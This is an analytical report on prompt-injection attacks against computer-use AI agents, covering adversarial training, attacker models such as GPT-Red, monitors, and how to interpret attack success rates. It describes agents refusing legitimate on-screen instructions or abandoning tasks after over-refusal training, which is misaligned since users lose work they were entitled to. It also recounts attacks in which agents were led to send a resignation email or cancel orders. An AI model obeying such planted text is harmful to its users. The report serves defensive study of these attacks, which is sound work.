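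The choice of scenarios matters more, because older versions of the model had failed in all of them at some point. On a fairer sample of attacks, an unprotected Operator would therefore have followed the attackers' instructions less than 62% of the time. If OpenAI's training data included these failures or similar ones, the drop to 23% would partly reflect fixes to known failures. The card doesn't say whether the scenarios were kept out of training.

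OpenAI also reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one truly concerning. A separate monitor caught that one. The 23% therefore overstates the danger within this test set. It doesn't measure how the model would respond to unfamiliar attacks, which OpenAI said it expected attackers to invent.

### Training on a prepared set of attacks

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks and rewards it for resisting them while it completes the user's task. Anthropic first described it in October 2024, in a brief mention of "adversarial interactions". In the same passage, which Willison quoted, Anthropic reported building internal test sets of prompt injections. It defined prompt injection as an attack by a malicious user and described the improvement as better recognition of adversarial prompts "from a user", so it is unclear how much of the training dealt with text that a stranger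 had planted on a page. For computer use, Anthropic recommended additional precautions, such as a separate virtual machine and limited access to sensitive data.

Google gave a much fuller account in 2025. Shi and colleagues describe how they built the training data for Gemini 2.5 in three steps.

1. They wrote a large and varied set of conversations in which the model uses tools, such as one that retrieves email. The conversations contained invented private information for an attacker to steal.
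2. They used automated search methods to find planted text that made the model give up the information, then used the results to generate many thousands more successful attacks.
3. For each successful attack, they produced a safe response. They ran the model again with an added warning not to reveal private information, and kept only the responses that ignored the attack and did what the user had asked.

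The warning helped to produce examples of safe responses. Supervised training then taught the model to give those responses to the original conversation, much as Wallace and colleagues had done for tasks such as summarising. Google added reinforcement learning, which doesn't need the third step because it rewards the model's own responses.

Google's 2025 computer-use model probably inherited some of this resistance from Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Shi and colleagues mostly tested text, with an attacker trying to trigger a single extra command. An agent that reads screenshots for dozens of rounds gives an attacker many more opportunities.

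In June 2026, Quiros wrote that Google had used "targeted adversarial training for computer use" in Gemini 3.5 Flash. The phrase suggests that Google trained the model on the right kind of task, but Quiros doesn't describe the attacks, the reward or the results. The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* noted that Google had published no research or red-team results to support the claim.

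Anthropic's later method also focuses on the web. In its post on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic says it plants injections in simulated web content during reinforcement learning. It rewards Claude for identifying the malicious instructions and refusing to follow them, even when they appear urgent or authoritative. Anthropic doesn't say in the post whether Claude must also finish the user's task to earn the reward. This matters because a model rewarded only for refusing could learn to abandon the task whenever a page looked suspicious.

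### Training the attacker as well

Once a model resists every attack in a prepared set, it has nothing more to learn from them, so OpenAI trains a second model to find new ones.

OpenAI described an automated attacker for its Atlas browser agent in December 2025. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which predicts how the agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, repeating the process several times before choosing a final version. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the strategies that succeeded.

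The record gives the attacker much more information than a verdict of success or failure would. If the agent opened a planted email but its reasoning flagged the request as suspicious, the attacker can see which details raised the suspicion. OpenAI doesn't show these reasoning traces to outsiders, so its own attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

In one test, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent read an email the attacker had planted in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says its attacker can steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. The company continuously trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, prioritizing attacks that currently succeed, and has released one such version to all Atlas users.

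GPT-Red, an attacker model that OpenAI announced in July 2026, extends this approach. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), it trains at the same time as a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a valid failure, and the defenders earn one for resisting the attack and completing their original tasks. If GPT-Red had planted the resignation email, the reward would favour a defender that ignored the email and wrote the out-of-office reply over one that stopped work when it read the email.

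Each practice scenario specifies what GPT-Red controls, such as a banner on a web page or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger or more varied attacks to keep earning rewards. OpenAI used as much computing power for this training as for some of its largest post-training runs. It had used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train each production model since GPT-5.3, and it used the finished GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI continued the approach with GPT-6 Astra.

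In a copy of a public red-teaming competition, GPT-Red faced scenarios it hadn't trained on. It broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. It also attacked an AI agent that managed a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how human red-teamers compare with automated ones. Anthropic writes that human researchers consistently outperform automated systems at discovering creative attacks. Both may be right, since the 84% figure is the share of scenarios GPT-Red broke and doesn't measure how original its attacks were. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* also says that automated red-teamers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work. OpenAI says the Atlas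 attacker did better, finding strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

### Evidence that models learn more than the known attacks

A model trained on thousands of injections may have learned what those injections look like but little about whose instructions to follow. Testers can check for this with a tool, a kind of attack or an attacker that was left out of training. A test with new web pages but a familiar attacker is less demanding than one with a new attacker.

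Google tested Gemini 2.5 with tools it had left out of the model's adversarial training. In one test, with five such tools and 1,799 prompts, the attack success rate per prompt was 18%, compared with 92% for Gemini 2.0. However, Google had developed those attacks against Gemini 2.0. Shi and colleagues then let three automated attackers adapt to Gemini 2.5. The table gives the share of test conversations in which the attack extracted a passport number. The adversarial training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

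| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report a reduction of approximately 47%. This figure is in percentage points. The average rate fell from about 89% to 42%, a relative reduction of about 53%. The average drop for each tool was also about 47 points, which looks like excellent generalisation from email to the calendar.

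But a real attacker can choose the method that works best. The strongest of the three attacks was TAP, which searches for effective wording in ordinary language. Against it, Gemini 2.5 revealed the passport number in about half the email conversations and nearly all the calendar ones. With the calendar, a tool it hadn't trained on, it was hardly better than its predecessor. The large average gain on the calendar came mostly from Beam Search, which uses strings of random-looking text that Gemini 2.5 had become very good at resisting. Gemini 2.5 also resisted Actor Critic better with both tools, although that method, like TAP, uses ordinary language.

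The two Gemini versions also differ in more than adversarial training, so the table doesn't isolate its effect as well as Operator's comparison does. Google used the same three attack methods in training and testing, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that protection against unknown attacks is therefore "unquantifiable". Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) calls Gemini 2.5 the company's most secure model family to date. That can be true even though the best attack on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 94.6% of the time, because the best attack on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 100% of the time.

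Wallace and colleagues left whole kinds of attack out of training, including attempts to extract passwords and injections through tools other than the browser. Robustness to the excluded kinds still rose by up to 34%. Guo and colleagues tested their model against people who adapted their attacks to its responses, and training raised its robustness from 63.8% to 88.2%. This is good evidence that the model learned to resist more than one attacker's habits, although it was experimental and the tests don't show it operating a screen. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) also tests whether narrow training transfers, using English conflicts between system and user text.

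OpenAI tested models in environments that it had kept out of training, but the attacker was still GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user is the attacker. For injections in outside content, which matter more for computer use, the failure rate was 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Astra reduced that rate to 0.21%.

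OpenAI used new attackers to test Astra's resistance to jailbreaks. Half the prompts in the fixed test came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. The card reports no such split for prompt injection. The closest substitute is a test with Gray Swan, an outside company, using attacks from Gray Swan's own competition. Astra failed about a third as often as Sol in that test, and about an eighteenth as often against GPT-Red. The two tests count failures differently, and Astra had safeguards enabled in the Gray Swan test, so the ratios aren't strictly comparable. Still, a smaller gain on Gray Swan's attacks is what one would expect if part of Astra's improvement was specific to GPT-Red.

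SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that GPT-Red is also weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and limited in injecting instructions through images. These gaps matter for agents that read screenshots because training against an attacker gives a model no practice in resisting the kinds of attack that the attacker can't produce.

Anthropic's post doesn't mention holding any attacks out of training. The company's internal attacker adapts, but it works by trying and combining techniques already known to work. Opus 4.5 resisted this attacker better than earlier models did, which shows progress against known techniques but not how Claude would respond to a new one.

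### Suspicion of legitimate instructions

Training can also make a model reject legitimate instructions. If nearly every on-screen instruction in the training data is an attack, the model may learn to treat all of them as attacks. The agent might then refuse to tick the box that accepts a shop's terms, or report the user's own to-do list as an attempted injection.

Wallace and colleagues found that their model followed harmless lower-ranked instructions almost as well as before on most tests, but did worse on two. One test consisted of permitted requests that looked like jailbreaks, and the other of innocent questions about the system message. The researchers had designed both to be difficult and didn't expect users to notice a change in normal use.

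To prevent over-refusal, Guo and colleagues added training tasks in which a password appears with a statement that it isn't confidential. Refusing to reveal it counts as a failure. Their model's score rose from 0.79 to a perfect 1.00 on the kind of task it had practised, but stayed about the same on a similar test from another source (0.91 before, 0.90 after).

General usefulness fell slightly. Graders preferred the trained version's answers to those of OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71%, and its score for user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its results in science and mathematics barely changed. OpenAI's post lists all of these figures under the heading "No capability regressions", but the paper reports slight regressions on the two chat measures.

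As evidence of usefulness, Google cites Gemini 2.5 Flash's high score on a public chatbot leaderboard. Shi and colleagues conclude that adversarial training need not make a model noticeably worse. To avoid making it worse, they kept the safe responses in the third step of their method close to what the model would normally write. For GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that general capabilities were unaffected and that it designed tests for over-refusal, but it doesn't say whether those tests include instructions on a screen.

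Chatbot leaderboards don't measure whether training has made an agent too cautious with ordinary pages such as order forms. A better test would use pairs of tasks that differ mainly in who wrote the instruction. For example, a to-do list might include "send the March invoices to the accountant", written by the user in one version and by a stranger with access to the list, who gives a different address, in the other. The agent should carry out the user's item, but ignore the stranger's or ask about it. Attack success rate alone wouldn't be enough to score this test, because an agent that ignored the whole list both times would have a rate of 0% without doing what the user asked.

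## How to read the reported attack success rates

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that no prompt injection had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 on a desktop when the model reasoned before acting, even with 200 attempts at each scenario. Three months later, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 28.0% for one attempt and 78.6% for 200 attempts against the same model in the same mode. The rates rose because the attacks were stronger. After Opus 4.5's perfect score, the old test could not measure further improvement, so Anthropic worked with Gray Swan, a red-teaming company, to find a stronger attacker.

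An attack success rate depends on the test as much as on the model's training. It depends on whether the attacks are fixed or adapt to the model, how many attempts the attacker gets, and whether the tester calculates the rate per attempt or per scenario. The surface tested, whether the model uses reasoning, and how closely the attacks resemble its training data also affect the rate. Unless stated otherwise, the scores below are for the model alone.

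### What the attacker has practised on

Replaying a fixed set of attacks makes models easy to compare. But Anthropic warns that a model may do well against known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, so the company also tests with attackers that learn.

Shade, a Gray Swan tool, combines automated search, reinforcement learning and ideas from people. For the coding test in the Opus 5 card of July 2026, Shade refined its attacks on 40 scenarios against earlier models, then attacked the new models in the same scenarios. Because the attacks had been adapted to other models, the test was closer to a fixed set of attacks for Opus 5, although Anthropic lists it as a test against adaptive attackers. The share of successful attempts fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. If Opus 4.8 was one of the models used to refine the attacks, part of that drop comes from attacks fitted to Opus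 4.8's weaknesses.

In other ways, these tests favour the attacker. In the February desktop test, the agent could always find the injection, and the scenarios were simpler than real work. Real attackers seldom know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone notices. For these reasons, Anthropic expects lower rates in real use.

But a real attacker may also use an attack that Shade didn't generate. In earlier cards, Anthropic reported on a live bug bounty in which people attacked its newest model directly. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card, so the model's low scores came without this check.

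### Why 200 attempts don't always succeed

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

In the February desktop test, Claude Opus 4.6 had an attack success rate of 17.8% for one attempt. From that rate, the formula gives 79% after eight attempts, 99% after 24, and almost 100% after 200. The reported rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%.

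The number of scenarios helps to explain the gap. The Opus 5 card reports 14 desktop scenarios, and every 200-attempt figure in that test is a multiple of one fourteenth, so 78.6% almost certainly means that attacks succeeded in 11 of the 14. In the other three, the attacker failed all 200 times. Even with a success rate of only 1.5% per attempt, an attacker would succeed at least once in 200 attempts about 95% of the time, so those three scenarios were probably far harder to attack than the average of 17.8% suggests.

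An invented example shows how an average hides this. Suppose a test has ten scenarios. In two of them half of all attempts succeed, and in the other eight none ever do. The average is 10% per attempt, and the formula predicts 88% after 20 attempts. But the attacker will break the two weak scenarios almost at once and never break the rest, so the true figure is 20%. In general, the correct calculation applies the formula to each scenario separately and then takes the average:

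(1/*n*) × Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ]

Here *n* is the number of scenarios and *p*ᵢ is the success rate in scenario *i*. The result is never higher than what the formula gives for the average success rate, and the gap grows as the rates vary more between scenarios.

Attempts also aren't independent when the attacker learns from them, but learning makes later attempts more likely to succeed, so it can't explain the shortfall. Repetition could explain it if the attacker kept trying variations on one failed idea. But if all 14 scenarios were equally hard, the 200 attempts would have to be as effective as only about eight independent ones to produce 78.6%. Large differences in difficulty between the scenarios are a more plausible explanation.

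The results for Opus 5 varied by scenario. With reasoning on, about 15 of the 2,800 desktop attack attempts against it succeeded (0.54%), all in one scenario. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5% of 200 attempts, while all 2,600 attempts in the other 13 scenarios failed.

The same pattern appears in other tests. The table compares the formula's result with the reported share of scenarios that the attacker broke. For the Gray Swan benchmark, described below, it uses an estimated equivalent of that share. All the models had reasoning turned on.

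| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, desktop | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, desktop | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 62.8% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Sonnet 5, browser | 0.93% | 10 | 9% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The browser rows for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 show how much the unit can change a comparison. The share of attempts that succeeded was four times as high against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5. But the attacker succeeded at least once in 11 of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 9 against Sonnet 5, a difference that chance could easily produce. When an attack worked on Opus 5, it tended to work again in the same scenario, whereas the few successes against Sonnet 5 were spread across scenarios.

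The more useful unit depends on the attacker. The share of attempts that succeed matters to someone who plants a single text on a public page for thousands of agents to read. An attacker who wants one company's files, and can keep sending it emails, cares whether repeated attempts will eventually work. Neither figure is the risk for a particular user, whose situation may resemble the scenarios where an attack succeeded or those where every attack failed.

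Both figures are also imprecise because they come from only 14 scenarios. If we treat the scenarios as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 52% to 92% for 11 out of 14, and about 1% to 31% for Opus 5's one out of 14.

### OpenAI's results

OpenAI reports how often a model resists an attack, so readers have to subtract its scores from 100% to compare them with Anthropic's. In July 2025, OpenAI reported four scores for ChatGPT agent and, for three of them, also gave results for both versions of Operator.

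| Share of attacks resisted | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions, text browser | – | – | 99.5% |
| Irrelevant instructions, visual browser | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Exfiltration of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Exfiltration of data the agent must fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

In the third row, the attacker wants something the model already has in its context, such as an address the user typed earlier. In the last row, the agent would first have to find the information, for example by opening a mailbox.

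ChatGPT agent was better than o3 Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse on both kinds of data theft. A third of the attacks in the last row succeeded, which the 95% score alone doesn't show. OpenAI doesn't state the number of cases beside the scores. With 100 cases per agent, the eight-point gap in the last row could easily be chance, but with 500 it probably wouldn't be.

All three agents did worst when they had to fetch the data, even though the attack then requires more steps from them. The cases in that row may have been harder to resist. OpenAI based the visual-browser tests on scenarios found in red teaming. If the red-teamers found them by attacking an early ChatGPT agent, that selection would make the agent look worse. Much the same happened with Operator's 31 scenarios. The 99.5% came from computer-generated examples in a text browser, so the type of browser and the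 source of the attacks may both have helped make it higher than the 95%.

OpenAI later tested its general models on attacks in connectors, which link a model to accounts such as email, and in function calls, which models use to operate other software. The table gives the scores from OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

| Share of attacks resisted | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
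|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors, March card | 78.1% | 97.9% | 99.8% | – |
| Connectors, April card | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 96.3% |
| Function calls, March card | 100% | 99.6% | 97.8% | – |

In the March card, OpenAI explains that both tests are splits of its training data and therefore don't show whether a model can resist new attacks. A poor result would still be worrying, because the model has trained on material of the same kind. GPT-5.4 failed 2.2% of the function-call attacks, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.2.

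GPT-5.5 failed 3.7% of the connector attacks, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI reports the scores without commenting on the increase in failures. The April card describes the connector attacks as "known" but doesn't repeat the remark about training data, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.5 failed on material it had seen in training.

GPT-5.1's connector score also differs by 13 points between the two cards, which were published seven weeks apart. OpenAI says it takes comparison scores from the latest versions of older models, which may explain some of the difference. It may also have changed the test. Either way, comparing models within one card is more reliable than comparing them across two. Neither test requires a model to read a screenshot, so neither directly measures the safety of computer use.

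For GPT-5.6, OpenAI switched to attacks generated by GPT-Red. TechRepublic reports rates of 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, compared with Sol's 3.77%, for attacks in outside content. Sol's rate is almost the same as GPT-5.5's 3.7% on connectors, but the attacks are different, so the similar rates don't mean the two models are equally robust.

OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. These figures are averages per query, not the share of scenarios in which a model withstands a persistent attacker. Both models had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

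The ranking of the three GPT-5.6 models depended on which attacks were used. Luna did slightly better than Terra against GPT-Red, and Terra slightly better than Sol. On attacks that people had found in a Gray Swan competition, the order was reversed and the differences were much larger. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. A developer that relied on GPT-Red alone would have rated Luna the most robust of the three, even though it was the most vulnerable to the competition attacks. Perhaps the smaller models learned to resist the kinds of attacks GPT-Red uses without learning as much about resisting injections in general.

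### Claude on the desktop

The next table shows the results of Anthropic's main models on the company's three desktop tests. All the models used extended thinking, the mode in which Claude reasons at length before it acts.

| Card | Model | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, original attacker | Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| February 2026, stronger attacker | Opus 4.5 | 28.0% | 78.6% |
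| February 2026, stronger attacker | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 50.0% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 7.1% |

Opus 4.6 resisted single attempts better than Opus 4.5, but when the attacker could keep trying, it succeeded in the same number of scenarios against both models. Opus 5 improved on both measures.

Anthropic said in February that it would use the stronger attacker in all future reports. If it did, the fall from 17.8% to 0.54% in five months is a large improvement on one test. It is less certain that the improvement extends to other desktop tasks. Anthropic says that its models never saw the environments of its latest browser test in training, but it does not say the same alongside its desktop results. A developer that works with the same 14 scenarios for months may make choices that improve its results on them, even without training on them.

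Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 against both attackers, and the success rate depended very much on which one it used. With the model's extended thinking off, the original attacker succeeded in 0.29% of single attempts and broke one of the 14 scenarios, while the stronger attacker succeeded in 20.0% and broke 12 of them. Anthropic's later edition of the card, which includes changes up to 6 March, lists no correction to the injection results.

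Turning on reasoning lowers a model's attack success rate in some tests and raises it in others. In November, it lowered the single-attempt rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 28.4% to 14.2%. Against the stronger attacker in February, Sonnet 4.5 did worse with reasoning (41.8%) than without it (19.0%). Gray Swan and Anthropic had looked for a stronger attacker because Opus 4.5 resisted every attack when it reasoned, so the new one may have been especially good at misleading models that reason. In July, reasoning lowered Opus 4.8's rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03% but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. A rate reported without saying whether reasoning was on may therefore be much too high or too low for the setting someone uses.

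### Claude in the browser

Anthropic also changed its browser test twice. In November, an attacker that combined known techniques had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic counted only attacks that the agent encountered, since an agent that gets lost may never reach the page with the planted text. Another Claude model judged whether each attack had worked, and Anthropic says this model sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. In its post on prompt injection defences, Anthropic reports attack success rates of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 and 13.8% for Sonnet 4.5.

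By February, the test had 389 scenarios with 10 attempts each, and a program checked the outcomes. Opus 4.5's attack success rate with extended thinking was 6.40%, slightly lower than before, while Sonnet 4.5's was 20.45%, well above its earlier result. The two rates moved in opposite directions, so readers can't convert old scores into new ones with a simple adjustment.

The July card uses 129 environments with attacks by professional red-teamers. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent would always see the attack, so an agent could not miss it by getting lost.

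| Card | Model | Success per attempt | Scenarios broken within 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 6.40% | 18.77% |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 0.29% | 2.06% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 62.8% |
| July 2026 | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 55.0% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 8.5% |
| July 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 7.0% |

Opus 4.8 may have been no easier to attack than Opus 4.6, even though the table lists an attack success rate a hundred times higher for it. The attacks on the two models came from different sources, and neither card includes results for both. The drop from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is better evidence of progress because both models faced the same attacks.

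Opus 4.8's attack success rate was much higher in the browser than in coding, but people wrote the browser attacks, while the coding attacks came from Shade. When Shade was also used on the desktop, the rate was 7.14%, almost the same as the 7.03% in coding. VentureBeat's article on the Opus 4.8 card attributes the higher browser rate to moving the same class of attack to another surface, but the source of the attacks may explain more of that result than the browser does.

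Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, makes this more plausible. Shade succeeded in 0.45% of attempts against it in coding and 0.82% on the desktop, but the professional red-teamers' attacks succeeded in 29.7% in the browser. Someone who saw only the Shade results would think Mythos 5 was about as robust as Opus 5. Using the same attackers on every surface would show how much of the gap comes from the browser.

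Anthropic always runs some safeguards in Claude's browser product, so nobody uses it in exactly this condition. With the strongest set of safeguards on, none of the July attacks succeeded against Opus 5.

### Two figures for Sonnet 4.6

Readers may see attack success rates of both 1.29% and 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The browser tables in Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 system cards don't include this model, but the arithmetic gives some indication of which tests the figures come from.

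The lower figure, 1.29%, probably comes from the February browser test, where it would equal five of 389 scenarios. It doesn't fit a count of scenarios in the later test with 129 environments, where one broken scenario would give 0.78% and two would give 1.55%. The source isn't certain, because a count of attempts could produce 1.29% in several tests.

The higher figure fits 654 successes in the 1,290 attempts from the test with professional red-teamers. It could also be an estimate from the Gray Swan benchmark, which averages probabilities and so can produce almost any percentage. It can't be a share of 129 scenarios, because 65 successes would give 50.4% and 66 would give 51.2%.

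Most likely, the lower figure counts scenarios tested against Anthropic's older automated attacker, and the higher one counts attempts using human-written attacks. If so, the difference resembles the one between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 and doesn't mean that Sonnet 4.6 changed.

It is harder to tell whether safeguards were on. The lower figure could have been measured with or without them, since in February the attacker broke 2.06% of scenarios both for Opus 4.6 without safeguards and for Sonnet 4.5 with the updated safeguards. The higher figure was almost certainly for the model alone if it came from the red-teamers' browser test, where Opus 4.8's rate fell to 0.08% with the strongest safeguards.

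Anthropic says in the Sonnet 5 card that the model resists injections better than Sonnet 4.6, but that would be true with either figure as the baseline. Neither figure is safe to use in a comparison with another model until someone matches both to rows in Anthropic's tables.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark lets readers compare models from several developers. Gray Swan built it with Anthropic, other developers, AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has 28 scenarios in coding, computer use and other tool use. In a competition, people looked for injections that would make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making an unwanted payment. Anthropic's July results use 1,130 attacks from the competition, chosen because they worked well across different models.

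The attacks are fixed, with about 40 per scenario on average, so "within 15 attempts" presumably means the chance that at least one of 15 attacks from this set succeeds. Shade's 200 attempts on a desktop are different because Shade can revise its attacks.

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
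| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The figure for Fable 5 comes from Anthropic's chart, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With one attempt, the attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against Opus 4.8 and 3.1% against Sol.

An average of 2.0% over 28 scenarios could mean that every scenario carries a small risk, or that an attacker would succeed 56% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 27. The order of the top three models is therefore not very informative, because one weak scenario could account for all the differences between them. The gap between Opus 5 and Sol is much larger, at 18 points, so Sol must have been severely vulnerable in at least five more scenarios, or less severely in many more.

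The comparison between developers has weaknesses. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some. Any such safeguards would favour its competitors, so they can't explain Claude's lead. The choice of attacks might explain it, because a benchmark limited to attacks that work on many models leaves out those that exploit a weakness in just one, and so makes a model with unusual weaknesses look safer than it is. Anthropic also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't directly comparable, because participants attacked that model in the competition that supplied the attacks. The benchmark also pools coding, tool use and computer use, so Opus 5's 2.0% isn't its rate for computer use alone.

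An older Gray Swan benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, is easy to confuse with this one. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% for that model after one, 10 and 100 attempts. Anthropic published two charts from the older benchmark, one covering only injections in outside content and the other also including attacks by the user, so anyone quoting these rates needs to check which chart they come from. Anthropic later retired the benchmark because its models were at or near the best possible score. The difference between 63% and Opus 5's 2.0% doesn't measure progress, because the attacks and the number of attempts both changed.

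In September 2026, OpenAI reported that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported 20.0% for Sol. Both companies used Gray Swan's attacks, but OpenAI used 1,810 from the competitions in the first quarter and April, while Anthropic used 1,130 from the first quarter alone. OpenAI's larger set was probably harder, although changes to Sol or its safeguards could also have affected the result.

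A rate of 4.8% for Opus 5 appeared alongside Astra's 8.5% that month. OpenAI's text gives rates only for Astra and Sol, so the 4.8% needs checking against the chart before anyone relies on it. If it comes from the enlarged set, it doesn't contradict the earlier 2.0%. Opus 5's rate would have more than doubled between the sets while Sol's rose by about a third, but new attacks needn't affect all models equally. If the benchmark still had about 28 scenarios, a single scenario where the success rate went from 0% to 100% would add 3.6 points to the average, more than Opus 5's entire 2.8-point increase.

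Astra looks more than four times as vulnerable as Opus 5 if its 8.5% is compared with Opus 5's 2.0%, but about 1.8 times as vulnerable if it is compared with Opus 5's 4.8%. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without them in July. If the September figure for Opus 5 was also measured without safeguards, the gap between the models themselves could be wider than the scores suggest.

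## Safeguards around the model

In Anthropic's browser test of July 2026, 31.5% of professional red-teamers' attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded. When Anthropic switched on its strongest safeguards, one attempt in 1,290 succeeded. On the desktop, safeguards hardly helped the same model. The share of protection that comes from training rather than from safeguards around the model therefore depends on the product.

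### What the layers do

Injection monitors, such as the one that could pause Operator, look for planted instructions in whatever the agent reads. Other safeguards check what the agent is about to do, so they can stop a payment to a stranger even if the planted text that prompted it looked harmless.

Developers also block sites they know to be illegal or dangerous. This does little against prompt injection, since an attacker can plant instructions in a review on a respectable shop's website. Network limits are stricter. An agent that can reach only its company's booking site can't upload data to an attacker's server, even if it tries to. Google tells developers that a list of permitted sites is more secure than a list of forbidden ones. It also advises them to run the agent in a virtual machine or a browser profile with few permissions, to limit the damage from errors.

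Watch mode relied on the user to catch mistakes. On sites where mistakes could do more harm, such as email services, Operator paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. A user who saw the agent open the wrong message could step in. But the feature only checked that someone was there, and a person who has to watch an agent answer email saves little time by using it.

Google's safety service can allow a proposed action, block it or require confirmation. Its seven policy categories cover payments, changes to sensitive records, messages, new accounts, changes to files, privacy and cookie banners, and legal terms. Developers can switch off some of these categories. In Google's example, a developer who wants an agent to archive old logs disables the category for changes to files. This avoids many confirmation requests, but it also removes the check if the agent starts changing files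 in the wrong folder.

The service can also scan screenshots for planted instructions and block the agent when it finds them, but only if the developer turns this on. Google's sample code for confirmations prints the service's explanation and then returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. Google presumably expects developers to replace this placeholder, but an agent that uses it unchanged will appear to ask for permission and then proceed without it. Google DeepMind described an earlier version of the service in its October 2025 model card but gave no scores for it, so its effect is unknown.

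### Operator's monitor

OpenAI tested Operator's monitor on 77 injection attempts from red-teaming sessions. The monitor caught 76 of them (99% recall), and Operator resisted the borderline case that the monitor missed. OpenAI also reports 90% precision. The monitor raised 46 false alarms on 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, about one per 300 screens.

The 90% precision must come from a different set of harmless screens, because precision would be 62% if the 76 correct alarms and the 46 false ones came from the same test.

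In daily use, attacks are rarer than in a test, so precision would be much lower. Suppose that one screen in 10,000 contains an attack (an invented figure). A million screens would then include 100 attacks. The monitor would catch about 99 of these and raise about 3,360 false alarms, so only about 3% of its warnings would point to real attacks.

A monitor like this can still be worth having, because it would miss only about one attack in those million screens and a false alarm only makes the user pause. But if false alarms are independent, the monitor would wrongly interrupt about 15% of tasks that take 50 screens. These interruptions could cause the same fatigue as needless confirmations.

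In May 2025, OpenAI called this monitor the "primary layer of defense" against prompt injection in o3 Operator and credited the model itself with only "some base level of resilience". The figures support that ranking, since the monitor missed one attempt in 77, while the model's susceptibility was 20%, down from 23% for the first Operator.

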